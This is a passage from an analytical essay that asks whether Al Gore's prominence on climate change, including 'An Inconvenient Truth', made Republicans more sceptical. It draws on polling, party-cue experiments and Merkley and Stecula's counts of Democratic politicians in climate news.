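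So any effect on most Republicans must have come through news and conversation about Gore, which reached a far larger audience. Grist reported in 2007 that 39.9 million people watched the Academy Awards at which the film won, about ten times as many as had seen it in cinemas. Gore also went on Oprah Winfrey's talk show, which had 49 million viewers a week, according to the Sightline Institute, though not all of them would have seen his episode. He featured in 16% of network television stories on climate change in 2006 and 23% in 2007, according to The Conversation's *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*. Brulle found that public concern rose when the news mentioned the film more often.

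People who came across the film this way might have heard a sentence about sea levels, but they saw little of the lecture that made viewers in the studies more concerned. They mostly saw Gore himself, holding an award in front of a friendly audience. The film quite possibly persuaded most of the people who watched it and put off some of those who only heard about it. The studies can't show whether this happened, because they didn't include people who hadn't watched the film.

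### Nisbet's advice to Gore

Matthew Nisbet, who researches how the public learns about science, was an early critic of the idea that the film had transformed opinion. In a 2008 post, "Big Think's *Inconvenient Truth*," he wrote that public opinion had changed very little in the two years since the premiere. He argued that Americans who were already concerned had come to feel more strongly, while many others still disregarded the problem.

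The first part of Nisbet's claim holds up on most measures, but the second is less certain. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who worried a great deal about global warming rose in both parties in the first year, but by March 2008 it was back within two points of its level before the film in each party. Pew's polls fit Nisbet better, because the share calling global warming a very serious problem rose slightly among Democrats and fell slightly among Republicans, but changes that small could easily be chance. Any increase in how strongly the already concerned felt had mostly faded by the time he wrote, as had the rise in offset purchases.

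Later that year, CNN reported that Gore would speak to a stadium crowd of 70,000 on the last night of the Democratic convention. In Big Think's *Gore at the Democratic Convention*, Nisbet, who called himself a big fan of Gore, wrote that if Gore meant to make climate change his life's work, he needed to give up openly partisan appearances and speeches. Most people put little effort into forming a view on an issue like this, and Nisbet argued that they could judge it by ideology alone as long as the leading voice on climate was also a major Democratic activist. He noted that conservatives had derided even the Nobel Prize as "the Kentucky Derby of the world left."

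This was sensible advice, but it probably came too late to help much. Most Republicans had made up their minds about Gore long before the convention, and skipping one speech would hardly have made him seem neutral to people who had voted against him in 2000. The advice might have helped more in 2002, when he could have left party politics before becoming the best-known advocate on climate change, though Republicans would still have remembered the recount.

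### Did the film draw scientists into politics?

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues in *The Legacy of Al Gore's "An Inconvenient Truth" 20 Years Later* (2026) that the film's most important legacy was to turn climate scientists into political advocates, and that this is still reducing public trust in science. If he is right, the film could have affected Republicans who never saw it and cared little about Gore, by changing the behaviour of the experts they would otherwise have listened to.

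Pielke's main evidence is Gore's February 2009 speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society. Gore told the audience to "leave this city after this meeting and start getting involved in politics", while keeping their day jobs. They gave him a standing ovation of more than a minute. The association's president, the Harvard oceanographer James McCarthy, who had advised on the film, said that no individual deserved more credit for public acceptance of climate science. Pielke objected at the time to a slide that used a rising count of disasters as evidence of worsening weather, and Gore's office withdrew it within days. Pielke complains more about the scientists who had applauded it.

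Scientists paid attention to the film. Mother Jones' *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) reports that when the Associated Press called 100 climate scientists in June 2006, 19 had already seen it. That was a far higher share than among the public, and the 19 approved of its science. The Conversation reports that in a survey of members of two American scientific societies, one for meteorology and one for geophysics, 72% of those who had seen and rated the film called it somewhat or very reliable.

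The film turned John Cook, who wrote that review, into an advocate. He hadn't thought much about climate change before 2006. Watching the film led to arguments with relatives who rejected the science. He founded the website Skeptical Science to answer such objections, and then became a researcher in climate communication. He says he knows of many other climate communicators who started the same way. This supports Pielke's claim that the film recruited people, though Cook became a researcher only afterwards.

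It is much harder to show that the film changed the politics of scientists in general. Pielke cites figures from Nisbet's report *Climate Shift*, in which 55% of AAAS members in 2009 were Democrats, 6% were Republicans, and more than half called themselves liberal. But one survey from three years after the film can't show a change. If anything, it suggests that Gore was speaking to people who already agreed with him, and Pielke himself calls the audience a choir. McCarthy was working with Gore before the film came out. Pielke also sees Gore as part of a broader trend of scientific leaders associating with Democrats, and AI Impacts traces the alliance between climate scientists and Democrats in Congress to the 1980s.

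Pielke offers no polling for the claim about public trust. The best test would be a question about trust in climate scientists, asked of Republicans and Democrats before and after 2006. Gallup's question on whether most scientists believe that warming is occurring is a weaker substitute, because people can know what scientists believe without trusting them. The partisan gap on that question grew more slowly in the two years after the film than before it, then much faster between 2008 and 2010. Gore's speech to the scientists falls in that later period, but so do the recession and Obama's first year, and few Republicans would have heard of a talk at a scientific meeting.

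Survey research from around the same time, described on Columbia University's State of the Planet site, sorted Americans into six groups by their views on global warming. The two most worried groups trusted scientists most, while the two most sceptical trusted family and friends most. In the most sceptical group, the Dismissive, 46% strongly distrusted university professors. Scientists may have lost these people's trust by taking sides, but it is equally possible that people who reject global warming distrust whoever tells them about it.

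The Dismissive were also only about 10% of respondents in a 2011 survey by Leiserowitz's team, far fewer than the number of Republicans. Inside Climate News' *Most Americans Want Scientists, Not Politicians, to Lead Climate Debate* reported from the same survey that most Americans still preferred to hear about the climate from scientists. This is some evidence against Pielke's argument, since Gore had told scientists to get involved in politics two years earlier.

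## Do people judge a warning by the party of the person who gives it?

Most Republicans never saw *An Inconvenient Truth*, so if Gore changed their minds, he did it mostly through news coverage of him. That could only happen if people change their view of an issue when they learn who is on which side. Political scientists have tested this on issues from welfare to vaccines, and several have used messages about climate change. People do respond to a speaker's party, but the effect is usually much smaller than the existing disagreement between the two parties. They also still learn from arguments that their own party's leader rejects.

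### How a party's position reaches voters

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message changes someone's opinion only if they receive it, meaning that they notice and understand it, and then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages, but they are also better at spotting those that clash with their side's views, and they reject more of them.

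As an example with invented numbers, suppose Democratic politicians call for action on climate change and Republican politicians oppose it. Democratic voters accept the call 80% of the time, however closely they follow the news. Republican voters accept it less often the more they know about who is making it.

| How closely the voter follows politics | Chance of receiving the call | Chance that a Republican accepts it | Republicans persuaded | Democrats persuaded |
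|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 10% | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Casually | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Closely | 90% | 10% | 9% | 72% |

The parties end up with no gap among people who ignore politics and a 63-point gap among people who follow it closely. This fits Gallup's finding that the partisan gap on climate change is wider among college graduates. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* gives a similar explanation for graduates, which is that they are better at recognising partisan cues and working out what people like them think.

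The model also predicts that attentive people in both parties will accept the same message when politicians agree, and will split by party when politicians do. Zaller saw such a split in the later stages of the Vietnam War, and Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, sees one in the years before the Kyoto agreement of 1997.

Cues also help people who know very little about an issue. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 1997 what the greenhouse effect was, 38% picked a new advance in agriculture or a new architectural style, according to Guber. Someone who knows that little can't judge Gore's ice-core records, but can tell that he is a Democrat. Relying on people you trust is a sensible way to form a view on a technical subject, though it works badly when they are wrong.

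In the surveys that Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser ran around the Kyoto agreement, the people who knew least about global warming followed trusted politicians the most. This need not conflict with Zaller's model, because knowing about global warming is different from following politics. A voter could know that Clinton and Gore were promoting a treaty that Republicans disliked without knowing what carbon dioxide does.

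In this model, a Republican who rejects Gore's message keeps the opinion he had before, so there is no backlash. If Gore contributed to the fall in Republican belief after 2007, Republicans must have had a reason to move away from his position.

Affective polarization, or dislike of the other party's supporters, could lead people to reject a warning because they don't want to agree with an opponent. But dislike isn't the only possible reason. Gore had backed a tax on energy, so a Republican who opposed such taxes could reasonably guess that any climate policy Gore liked would include one. This inference works much better for policies than for facts, since Gore's support for a treaty is some evidence about the treaty but very little about glaciers.

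Opponents of climate policy helped people connect the issue with Gore. After a snowstorm in 2010, the family of Senator Jim Inhofe, a leading Republican critic of climate science, built an igloo and named it "Al Gore's New Home". Guber notes that Inhofe retold the story in February 2015, in the speech that ended with him throwing a snowball in the Senate.

### Following one party and recoiling from the other

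The best-known experiment on party labels is Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003). Cohen, a psychologist, gave students a description of a welfare programme, generous in one version and harsh in another. When he didn't mention parties, liberal students preferred the generous plan and conservative students the harsh one. When he told them which party in Congress backed the plan and which opposed it, they followed their own party's position, and the plan's content hardly mattered. The students said they had judged the plan on its details. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* describes them as unaware of the power of group identity.

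Cohen told students where both parties stood, so he couldn't show whether they were following their own party or reacting against the other. Goren, Federico and Kittilson (2009) tested the two effects separately by attaching one party's name at a time to statements of general values, such as equal opportunity. On the whole, people responded more strongly to the opposing party's name than to their own party's.

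Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, found the same with real politicians. During the 2008 presidential campaign, he asked people for their opinions on immigration reform and on help with housing foreclosures. Some read only a description of the policy, while others also read that Barack Obama supported it, or that John McCain did. Both candidates did support both policies, so Nicholson could truthfully attribute either policy to either man. He reports in a 2014 summary for the American Journal of Political Science that neither candidate won over any of his own party's supporters. But people in both parties were more likely to oppose a policy when they read that the other party's candidate supported it.

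Nicholson's result is close to what critics say about Gore, but it comes from one study of two issues during an election campaign. By then, loyal supporters had probably already absorbed their own candidate's positions, so hearing them again wouldn't have changed their views much. Other researchers do find that people follow their own side. In Hill and Huber (2019), people who were told how each party in Congress had voted on a bill moved towards their own party's position.

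A much larger set of experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic had mixed results. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran ten experiments on 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, before there was a vaccine, they asked 14,946 people how likely they would be to take one. They told most of them that somebody had endorsed it, such as their doctor, President Trump or Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert. About two-thirds of people who read no endorsement said they would probably take it. Trump's endorsement cut that share by nine points, with a margin of error of about five. Strong Republicans became slightly more willing to take it, but Democrats became less willing by a much larger amount.

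This is the claim about Gore with the parties reversed, in which Democrats turn against something because a Republican recommended it. But Trump wanted a vaccine approved before the election, and the question described a "fast-track approval process", so Democrats may have worried that he was rushing it. That would be a more reasonable response than opposing a vaccine just because he recommended it.

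Fauci's endorsement raised willingness to get vaccinated by 5.5 points, about equally in both parties. When Trump and Fauci were named together, their effects roughly cancelled out. So it helped that Fauci was an expert without a party, at least at that point. By April 2021, after Trump had attacked him, Fauci's average effect was slightly negative, though small enough to be chance. The April experiment included only people who were still unvaccinated, so the two results can't be compared directly.

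In that second experiment, the researchers were surprised to find that endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama lowered willingness by 10 and 11 points, among unvaccinated Democrats as well as Republicans. Dislike of the other party can't explain the drop among Democrats. The researchers suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had only weak ties to their party, or may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

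Other work suggests that people don't automatically recoil from the other party's views. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that people who know their own party's view and can answer on a sliding scale openly consider the other party's position too. In that setting, hearing from the other side can make people more moderate. People who have to choose between supporting and opposing a policy may look more hostile than they are.

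The strength of a cue also depends on the political setting. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2012), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, found that when people believe the parties are far apart, endorsements influence them more and arguments influence them less. If that is right, Gore's name would have mattered more in 2006 than in 1997, because politicians had moved further apart. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which people were less willing to follow their own party when they read that it had taken its position to please lobbyists and donors.

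People follow their own party in most of these experiments, with Nicholson's as the main exception. They are less consistent about rejecting what the other party supports. The clearest cases of rejection involve a famous politician whom the other side strongly dislikes, during a fight between the parties. Gore fits that description well. In 2007, Republicans disliked him far more than they disliked Obama, and Nicholson found that a year later Obama's name was enough to put some Republicans off a policy.

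### Cues and arguments together

Gore argued for climate policy as well as endorsing it, and people respond differently to arguments than to endorsements. Alexander Coppock, one of the researchers on the vaccine experiments, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that Democrats and Republicans who read facts and arguments about a political issue both move a little toward the evidence, by similar amounts, though they remain far apart.

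The pandemic experiments mostly fit this. In 2022, Baxter-King and colleagues told people who hadn't had a booster shot that doctors expected a winter surge and that boosters gave the best protection. This raised the share who planned to get one by more than eight points, with similar rises in both parties. In June 2021, support for a mask rule was six points higher when people learned that the government's public health agency recommended it, again with no difference by party. Some of their other messages had no effect in either party. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, because they were working quickly with public health officials, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

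Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether knowing their party leader's position can make people ignore an argument against it. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans, all Republicans who had voted for Trump or Democrats who had voted for Biden. Each person gave an opinion on five of 24 policies. Before answering, they read their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither.

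In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand and Tappin describe an experiment in which some Trump voters read that a 2014 Senate report had found that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of them also read that Trump had endorsed such techniques. The researchers expected this reminder to make people dismiss the argument, but the argument had about the same effect with or without it. The reminder did pull people towards Trump's position, often more strongly than the argument pulled them away. People seemed to treat the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and add them together.

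This result seems solid. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) repeated the analysis, ran further checks and got the same results. But the original experiment tested only whether loyalty to your own leader blocks an argument with no named source, while Gore's case would require an argument attributed to an opponent. It also told participants their leader's position without giving reasons for it, whereas a Republican who heard about Gore on conservative talk radio would also have heard reasons to think him wrong.

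If party cues and arguments add up even when an opponent makes the argument, the effect of a warning depends on how much of each a person gets. Viewers of the film got an hour and a half of argument along with the cue, while people who only saw Gore on the news got little but the cue. That could be why viewers in the studies became more concerned, even if Republicans who had only heard of the film became less concerned.

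### Climate messages with different speakers

None of the experiments described here put Gore's name on a message. The closest substitute is an unnamed group of Democratic politicians, which Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) compared with other sources in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*. In July 2018 they recruited 1,850 Americans through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each person read a short appeal for cleaner energy that stressed either flooding, drought and wildfires or the risk that climate change would lead to war. The appeal was attributed to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders, climate scientists or no one.

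Democrats hardly reacted to the speaker, mainly because most already agreed with the message as strongly as the questions allowed. But when Republican leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans became more likely to see climate change as a threat to the environment and to think that scientists agree about it. When Republican leaders made the security appeal, Republicans' belief that politics drives climate research fell by nearly a point on a seven-point scale. When Democratic leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans became more likely to think that politics drives climate research and that climate change is a hoax.

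That last result is backlash in the strict sense, because those Republicans moved away from the message compared with Republicans who read the same words from an unnamed source. But the study is too small to be strong evidence. About 185 people read each of the ten versions of the appeal, and only some of them were Republicans. The researchers asked seven questions, so there were 28 chances for a party leader's name to make a difference among Republicans. They report seven differences at a fairly loose standard of statistical significance, where chance alone would give about three. All seven went in the direction the researchers expected, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

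Military leaders made people in general more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, but didn't increase support for renewable energy. When climate scientists talked about war, they did worse than an unnamed source, weakening belief in warming and support for renewable energy laws. People may accept what scientists say about the atmosphere but doubt them on military matters. This suggests that speakers without a party aren't always effective.

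Religious leaders are another obvious choice to deliver the warning, since many conservatives are religious. In June 2015, Pope Francis published an encyclical, a formal letter to the Catholic Church, calling for action on climate change. Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) studied how Americans responded and found that conservative Catholics tended to see the pope as less credible on climate rather than change their views.

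A 2018 experiment by Benegal and Scruggs also fits the results for Republican leaders. It gave people false claims about climate science and then corrections from different speakers. According to Bolsen and colleagues' summary, a correction from Republican senators led Republicans to reject the false claim and made them more likely to accept that scientists agree and that humans cause warming. Republicans who say this are probably more believable because people don't expect it from their party and they have little to gain by it. Gore lacked this advantage because people expected him to say it.

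Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman described the same climate policies to people, crediting them to Democratic politicians in some cases and Republican politicians in others. Supporters of each party liked a policy more when it was credited to their own party. This was true of cap-and-trade, in which the government limits emissions and lets companies trade permits, and of a carbon tax that returns the money to taxpayers, which some conservatives favour. People also overestimated how strongly other members of their party would follow its politicians.

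That mistake seems to matter. In a related study, Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman found that Republicans were more likely to support a climate ballot proposal if Republican leaders had endorsed it, partly because the endorsement made them think other Republicans supported it too. A leader can therefore influence voters who don't care what the leader thinks but want to fit in with their friends and neighbours.

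A more recent experiment tested the effect of the speaker's party on opinions about solar geoengineering, a subject that most people knew little about. Solar geoengineering means cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with small particles in the upper atmosphere. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) showed 2,123 registered voters several messages about it. They varied the speaker's party, whether the speaker was a researcher or a podcaster, and whether the message presented geoengineering as an addition to cutting emissions, a replacement for it or a temptation to stop doing it. The table gives average answers on a scale from 0 to 10, with the gap calculated from their figures.

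| | Republican speaker | Democratic speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans' trust in the speaker | 4.07 | 3.04 |
| Democrats' trust in the speaker | 4.51 | 5.77 |
| Republicans' support for geoengineering | 3.85 | 3.48 |
| Democrats' support for geoengineering | 5.54 | 5.95 |
| Gap in support between the parties | 1.69 | 2.47 |

If everyone hears about geoengineering from a Republican instead of a Democrat, the gap between the parties shrinks by about a third. The speaker's party changed trust by more than a point but support by only about 0.4, so people may strongly dislike a messenger yet change their view of the subject only slightly. Swapping speakers didn't raise support nationally, because it fell among Democrats about as much as it rose among Republicans.

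Republicans trusted even a Republican speaker less (4.07) than Democrats did (4.51), which suggests that Republicans already distrusted the subject of climate, whoever raised it. The content of the message made little difference to either party's support. Magistro and colleagues didn't include a speaker without a party, so we can't tell from their results whether people were following their own party or reacting against the other.

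*A political spectrograph*, a 2026 study, found that naming the speaker's party barely changed where people placed a statement on the scale from left to right. This is evidence against the idea that party labels distort what people hear, so that a moderate statement sounds radical coming from an opponent. Republicans who disliked hearing about warming from Gore probably understood what he was saying well enough.

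All these experiments measure how people respond to a few messages within minutes. Gore spoke about climate change for decades, so his effect could have built up over time, or it could have stopped growing early because nearly every Republican already knew where he stood. The experiments don't show which happened. Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment too, but they also looked at Democratic politicians in climate news over a longer period.

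### Advertisements with conservative speakers

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale and elsewhere tested conservative messengers in a field experiment published in 2021. From 19 July to 20 August 2019, they ran online video advertisements in two congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. They chose the districts for their solid mix of Democrats and Republicans, according to Good Morning America. They randomly picked which postal areas in the districts would get the advertisements. Within those areas, Grist reported, an advertising company aimed them at conservatives in the middle of the range of views on climate change.

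The videos featured Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina; and Jerry Taylor, the president of a centrist think tank. Each spoke from personal experience. Keys said that rising seas were already affecting at least 19 American military bases. People in the chosen areas saw an average of about seven videos each.

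After the month ended, the researchers surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in areas that had received the advertisements, according to The Journalist's Resource.

| Share who agreed | No advertisements | Advertisements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 7 |
| Republicans: humans cause it | 19% | 29% | 10 |
| Republicans: it will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | 16 |
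| Democrats: global warming is real | 87% | 93% | 6 |
| Democrats: humans cause it | 76% | 85% | 9 |

These are large effects for online advertising. The survey included 540 Republicans, about 270 in each group, so each difference has a margin of error of about eight points. The seven-point rise in the share who think warming is real could therefore be due to chance. The other two rises among Republicans are probably real, though all the margins are somewhat wider because the study chose areas at random instead of individuals.

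The researchers designed the advertisements for Republicans, but they raised belief among Democrats nearly as much, so the partisan gap hardly changed. With the advertisements, the gap on whether warming is real fell from 54 points to 53, and the gap on whether humans cause it fell from 57 to 56. Conservative speakers persuaded people in both parties, which is what Coppock would expect from good arguments in general. This is a good result for an advocate who wants more people to accept the science, but one who wants to make the issue less partisan would need a different approach.

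The trial also had no group that saw the same arguments from a Democrat, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the speakers. Gore might have done half as well, or nearly as well, saying the same things about military bases. The researchers didn't measure how long the effect lasted, and The Journalist's Resource notes that heavily Republican districts might respond differently.

### Two Republicans who tried

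Gore himself tried getting Republicans to speak about climate change. In 2006 he founded the Alliance for Climate Protection, which in 2008 began an advertising campaign that it expected to cost $300 million over three years. One television ad showed Newt Gingrich, a Republican former speaker of the House, on a sofa in front of the Capitol with Nancy Pelosi, the Democrat who was then speaker. They said that they didn't always agree, but that the country had to act on climate change. Another ad put the conservative preacher Pat Robertson on a sofa with Al Sharpton, a liberal preacher. Gore did not appear in either ad.

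Jaffe (2018), in *Melting the Polarization Around Climate Change Politics*, points out that in 2008 leading politicians in both parties still agreed on what the science implied. In May that year John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, said that "time is short and the dangers are great". If Republicans simply followed their leaders, they should have become more worried, but their belief in warming was already falling and fell further over the next year. Other Republicans, such as Inhofe, were sending the opposite message, and McCain had never been the favourite of the party's conservatives.

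Nobody seems to have measured how the Gingrich ad affected opinion. It deliberately paired him with Pelosi, whom Republicans disliked intensely, so it gave them cues from both parties at once. Gingrich didn't stay with the cause for long. In April 2009 he testified in Congress against the Democrats' cap-and-trade bill, at the same hearings where Gore spoke for it. When he ran for president, rivals used the footage of him with Pelosi in attack ads. In November 2011 he told Fox News that making the ad was probably the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

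Mitt Romney, who won the nomination, had the same problem. Guber reports that when Romney said at a town hall meeting that he accepted the basic science, critics warned him that it amounted to "political suicide". The experiments assume that a Republican is available to deliver the message, but in real politics the Republicans with the most influence over their party's voters also have the most to lose by trying.

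Bob Inglis, who later appeared in the Yale advertisements, represented a very conservative part of South Carolina in Congress and had a conservative voting record. In 2009 he proposed a carbon tax that would return the money through lower payroll taxes, though he voted against the Democrats' cap-and-trade bill. In June 2010 he lost the Republican primary to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, by about 71% to 29%.

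Inglis had also annoyed his voters in ways unrelated to climate change. He had voted for the bank bailout in 2008 and against sending more troops to Iraq in 2007, and he had told constituents to turn off the conservative television host Glenn Beck. It was also a bad year for incumbents whom the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, saw as too moderate. His position on climate change probably contributed to a defeat that large, but it's hard to say whether he would have won without it. His loss therefore doesn't prove, as people often assume, that a Republican can't survive taking climate change seriously.

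Inglis is more useful as a witness to how cues work. He has often said that in his first spell in Congress, from 1993 to 1999, he dismissed climate change without looking into it, because all he knew was that Al Gore was for it. He changed his mind after urging from his son and a visit to scientists in Antarctica. A politician has stronger reasons than an ordinary voter to care which side an idea comes from, and Inglis was describing his views many years later. But if he remembers correctly, Gore's support for the cause was already putting at least one Republican off the subject years before the film.

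## Did Democratic politicians in the news make Republicans more sceptical?

Political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think many Republicans turned against climate science partly because Democrats supported it, as Bob Inglis says he did. They tested this by counting which politicians appeared in three decades of climate news and comparing the counts with polls. Their work is the most direct evidence that warnings from one party's politicians can make the other party's voters more doubtful. It is weaker evidence about Gore, because it treats Democratic politicians as a single group. Their estimates also imply that the extra news coverage from a film like his could offset most of the harm from featuring more Democrats.

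### Who spoke for each party

The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* summarises a 2018 study by the same researchers. The study examined a popular explanation for Republican doubt, that journalists who wanted to look balanced gave too much space to people who denied the science. It looked at climate coverage in large newspapers, on the three main television networks and on Fox News, a conservative cable channel. Between 1984 and 2014, people and groups who denied the science appeared in no more than 25% of articles. Industry groups became more common in the news, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, and most of those came around the time of the Kyoto treaty.

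They also found that 17% of climate stories featuring an expert also included a contrarian expert, compared with about 40% for genetically modified food and nuclear energy. Yet the public mostly hasn't divided by party over genetically modified food, which is a good argument against blaming balanced reporting for the divide over climate change.

Politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate stories around the time of Kyoto and in more than half by 2014. Democrats were far more visible than Republicans. At times Democrats featured in over half of all climate stories, while the Republicans' share fell after 2001, eventually to below 10%.

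Democrats were also more consistent than Republicans. Since the 1990s, between 90% and 100% of Democrats' messages had supported climate science or climate policy. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20% of Republicans' messages cast doubt on the science. In Obama's second term, after the rise of the Tea Party, more than 40% were hostile to the science or to policies for cutting emissions. The later figure includes opposition to policy and the earlier one doesn't, so comparing them exaggerates the change, though the researchers do describe a notable shift.

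They infer from this that Republican voters, who heard a clear message from Democrats and a muddled one from their own party, judged the issue by where the Democrats stood. That is plausible, but counting messages leaves out what politicians did. Bush rejected the Kyoto treaty within months of taking office, and Republican voters could learn their party's position from that alone.

George Marshall, a lifelong environmentalist, makes a different objection in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, a reply to the two researchers. He thinks 25% is a lot of attention for people who deny the science, and argues that it has more influence than the number suggests, because a confident performer with a good story is more persuasive than a nervous scientist who adds caveats to everything. Marshall has interviewed many professional opponents of climate science, and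 one told him, "We were all across conservative talk radio. Day and night." The researchers didn't study talk radio. If Republicans heard most of their side's message there, a count of newspapers and television would greatly understate how much they heard from their own party.

Marshall agrees with them on one point, somewhat reluctantly. He says environmentalists failed to engage people across the political spectrum and told a story that appealed mainly to their own supporters and funders.

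### How much of the coverage featured Gore

In their 2017 essay for The Conversation, Merkley and Stecula give Gore's share of climate stories in the year of the film and the year after.

| Share of climate stories featuring Gore | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 48% | 57% |
| Highest-circulation newspapers | 13% | 17% |
| Network television | 16% | 23% |

On Fox, 28% of the climate stories in 2006 and 17% in 2007 mentioned *An Inconvenient Truth*. Senator Inhofe appeared in none of Fox's climate stories in 2006 and only 1% in 2007. The researchers conclude that anyone who followed climate news in those years encountered Gore and his message.

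Republicans who watched Fox certainly saw Gore, but they may not have heard much of his message. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change* describes Frederick Mayer's study of television coverage, which found that Fox barely covered climate change until 2007. Mayer found that Fox then increased its coverage with stories that treated global warming as a hoax, in which scientists schemed with the United Nations, Gore and other liberals for bigger government. So the 48% for 2006 is a share of a small number of stories, and much of the 57% for 2007 probably came from people attacking Gore. A Republican watching Fox that year learned that a Democrat he disliked was worried about the climate, and heard from people he trusted that the worry was a fraud. Inhofe's absence matters little if Fox's own presenters and guests were making his case.

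Fox also reached fewer Republicans than people tend to assume. *Mass media and political polarization in the United States* (Stecula, 2018) used a large national survey to compare people's views with where they got their news. Watching Fox seemed to make people less supportive of the government cutting emissions, but only among a small group who got their news almost entirely from conservative sources. Most Republicans were unlikely to be in that group.

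For everybody else, the newspaper and network figures are a better guide. In 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize, Gore appeared in roughly one in six climate stories in the papers and nearly one in four on the networks. That is a large share for someone who held no office, but even that year more than three-quarters of the stories did not feature him.

### Linking the news to the polls

Counting who appeared in the news can't show whether the coverage changed anyone's mind, so Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, built an index of climate scepticism from 172 poll questions and checked whether it changed with the coverage.

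Pollsters had asked about the climate in many different ways, so a simple average of the answers would be meaningless. The usual solution, which the political scientist James Stimson set out in a book the researchers cite, is to compare each question only with itself. Suppose one question shows belief in warming falling by a tenth between two dates, and another shows it falling by a fifth. The method treats both as estimates of one underlying change, somewhere in between. This let the researchers track scepticism quarter by quarter from 2001 to 2014, both nationally and among Republicans, and year by year from 1986.

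To measure cues, they used a computer program to search the climate articles in two newspapers for politicians of each party. A ten-point rise in Democratic cues means, for example, that Democrats went from appearing in 30% of the articles to 40%. They also counted the articles to measure salience.

They then used a Granger test, which checks whether last quarter's news helps to predict this quarter's scepticism after accounting for last quarter's scepticism. If it does, and opinion doesn't help to predict the news, the news is more likely to be the cause. The test partly answers Marshall's question of whether politicians and journalists shape public opinion or simply respond to it. Democratic cues tended to come before rises in Republican scepticism.

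A ten-point rise in Democratic cues went with an increase in Republican scepticism of 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how far values typically fall from their average). The same rise in hostile cues from Republican politicians went with an increase of 0.4, so Republican voters seem to have followed their own side as well as reacting against the other. In their essay, the researchers write that the most likely explanation for Republican denial is clear signals from Democrats and not from Republicans. Their estimates support this only in the sense that Democrats were in the news much more often, not in the sense that Republicans responded more strongly to them.

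### How big the effect would be

If the index behaves like Gallup's question about whether warming has begun, 0.3 standard deviations is roughly two percentage points and 0.4 is roughly three. In the eight Gallup polls from 2001 to 2011 in the earlier table, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of about seven points.

That effect is small compared with the fall in the Republican share, which was 17 points between 2007 and 2010, or about 2.4 standard deviations. At 0.3 standard deviations for every ten-point rise in Democratic cues, the cues would have had to rise by 80 points to produce the whole fall. They couldn't have risen that much, because Democrats were never in much more than half the stories for long. A rise of 20 points would account for about four of the 17 points. These figures leave out any effect that builds up over several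 quarters, which could make the total larger. Even so, it would be surprising if Democratic cues explained most of the fall.

In their estimates, a hundred more climate articles in a quarter went with 0.4 standard deviations *less* scepticism. So a film that gets people writing about the climate makes Republicans less sceptical through the extra coverage and more sceptical through the extra Democrats in it. The table adds the two effects together for some hypothetical cases.

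| Extra articles per quarter | Rise in Democratic cues | Effect of attention | Effect of cues | Net change in Republican scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 10 points | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 20 points | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 50 | 20 points | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

In the second case, the two effects nearly cancel out, and Republican opinion would move by less than a point. They would cancel out fully if cues rose by about 13 points for every 100 articles. A film would have made Republicans less sceptical on balance if it brought in a lot of coverage and only a few more Democrats, and more sceptical if it mainly put Democrats into stories that newspapers would have run anyway.

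Nobody knows exactly which of these cases is closest to *An Inconvenient Truth*, but Gore was in 17% of the newspaper stories in 2007, so without him Democratic cues would have been at most 17 points lower. That is about 0.5 standard deviations, which corresponds to between three and four points of Republican opinion. The real effect was probably smaller, because some of those stories would have quoted another Democrat instead. However, the film would also have brought some extra coverage, which would have increased the effect.

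Even if the film's effects cancelled out among Republicans, it could still have widened the partisan gap. Democrats had no reason to recoil from Gore, so the extra attention would have raised their concern without a backlash to offset it. This fits fairly well with Gallup's polls from the film's first year, in which worry rose in both parties but slightly more among Democrats. On this account, Gore widened the gap slightly by persuading Democrats, while Republicans' views changed little or not at all.

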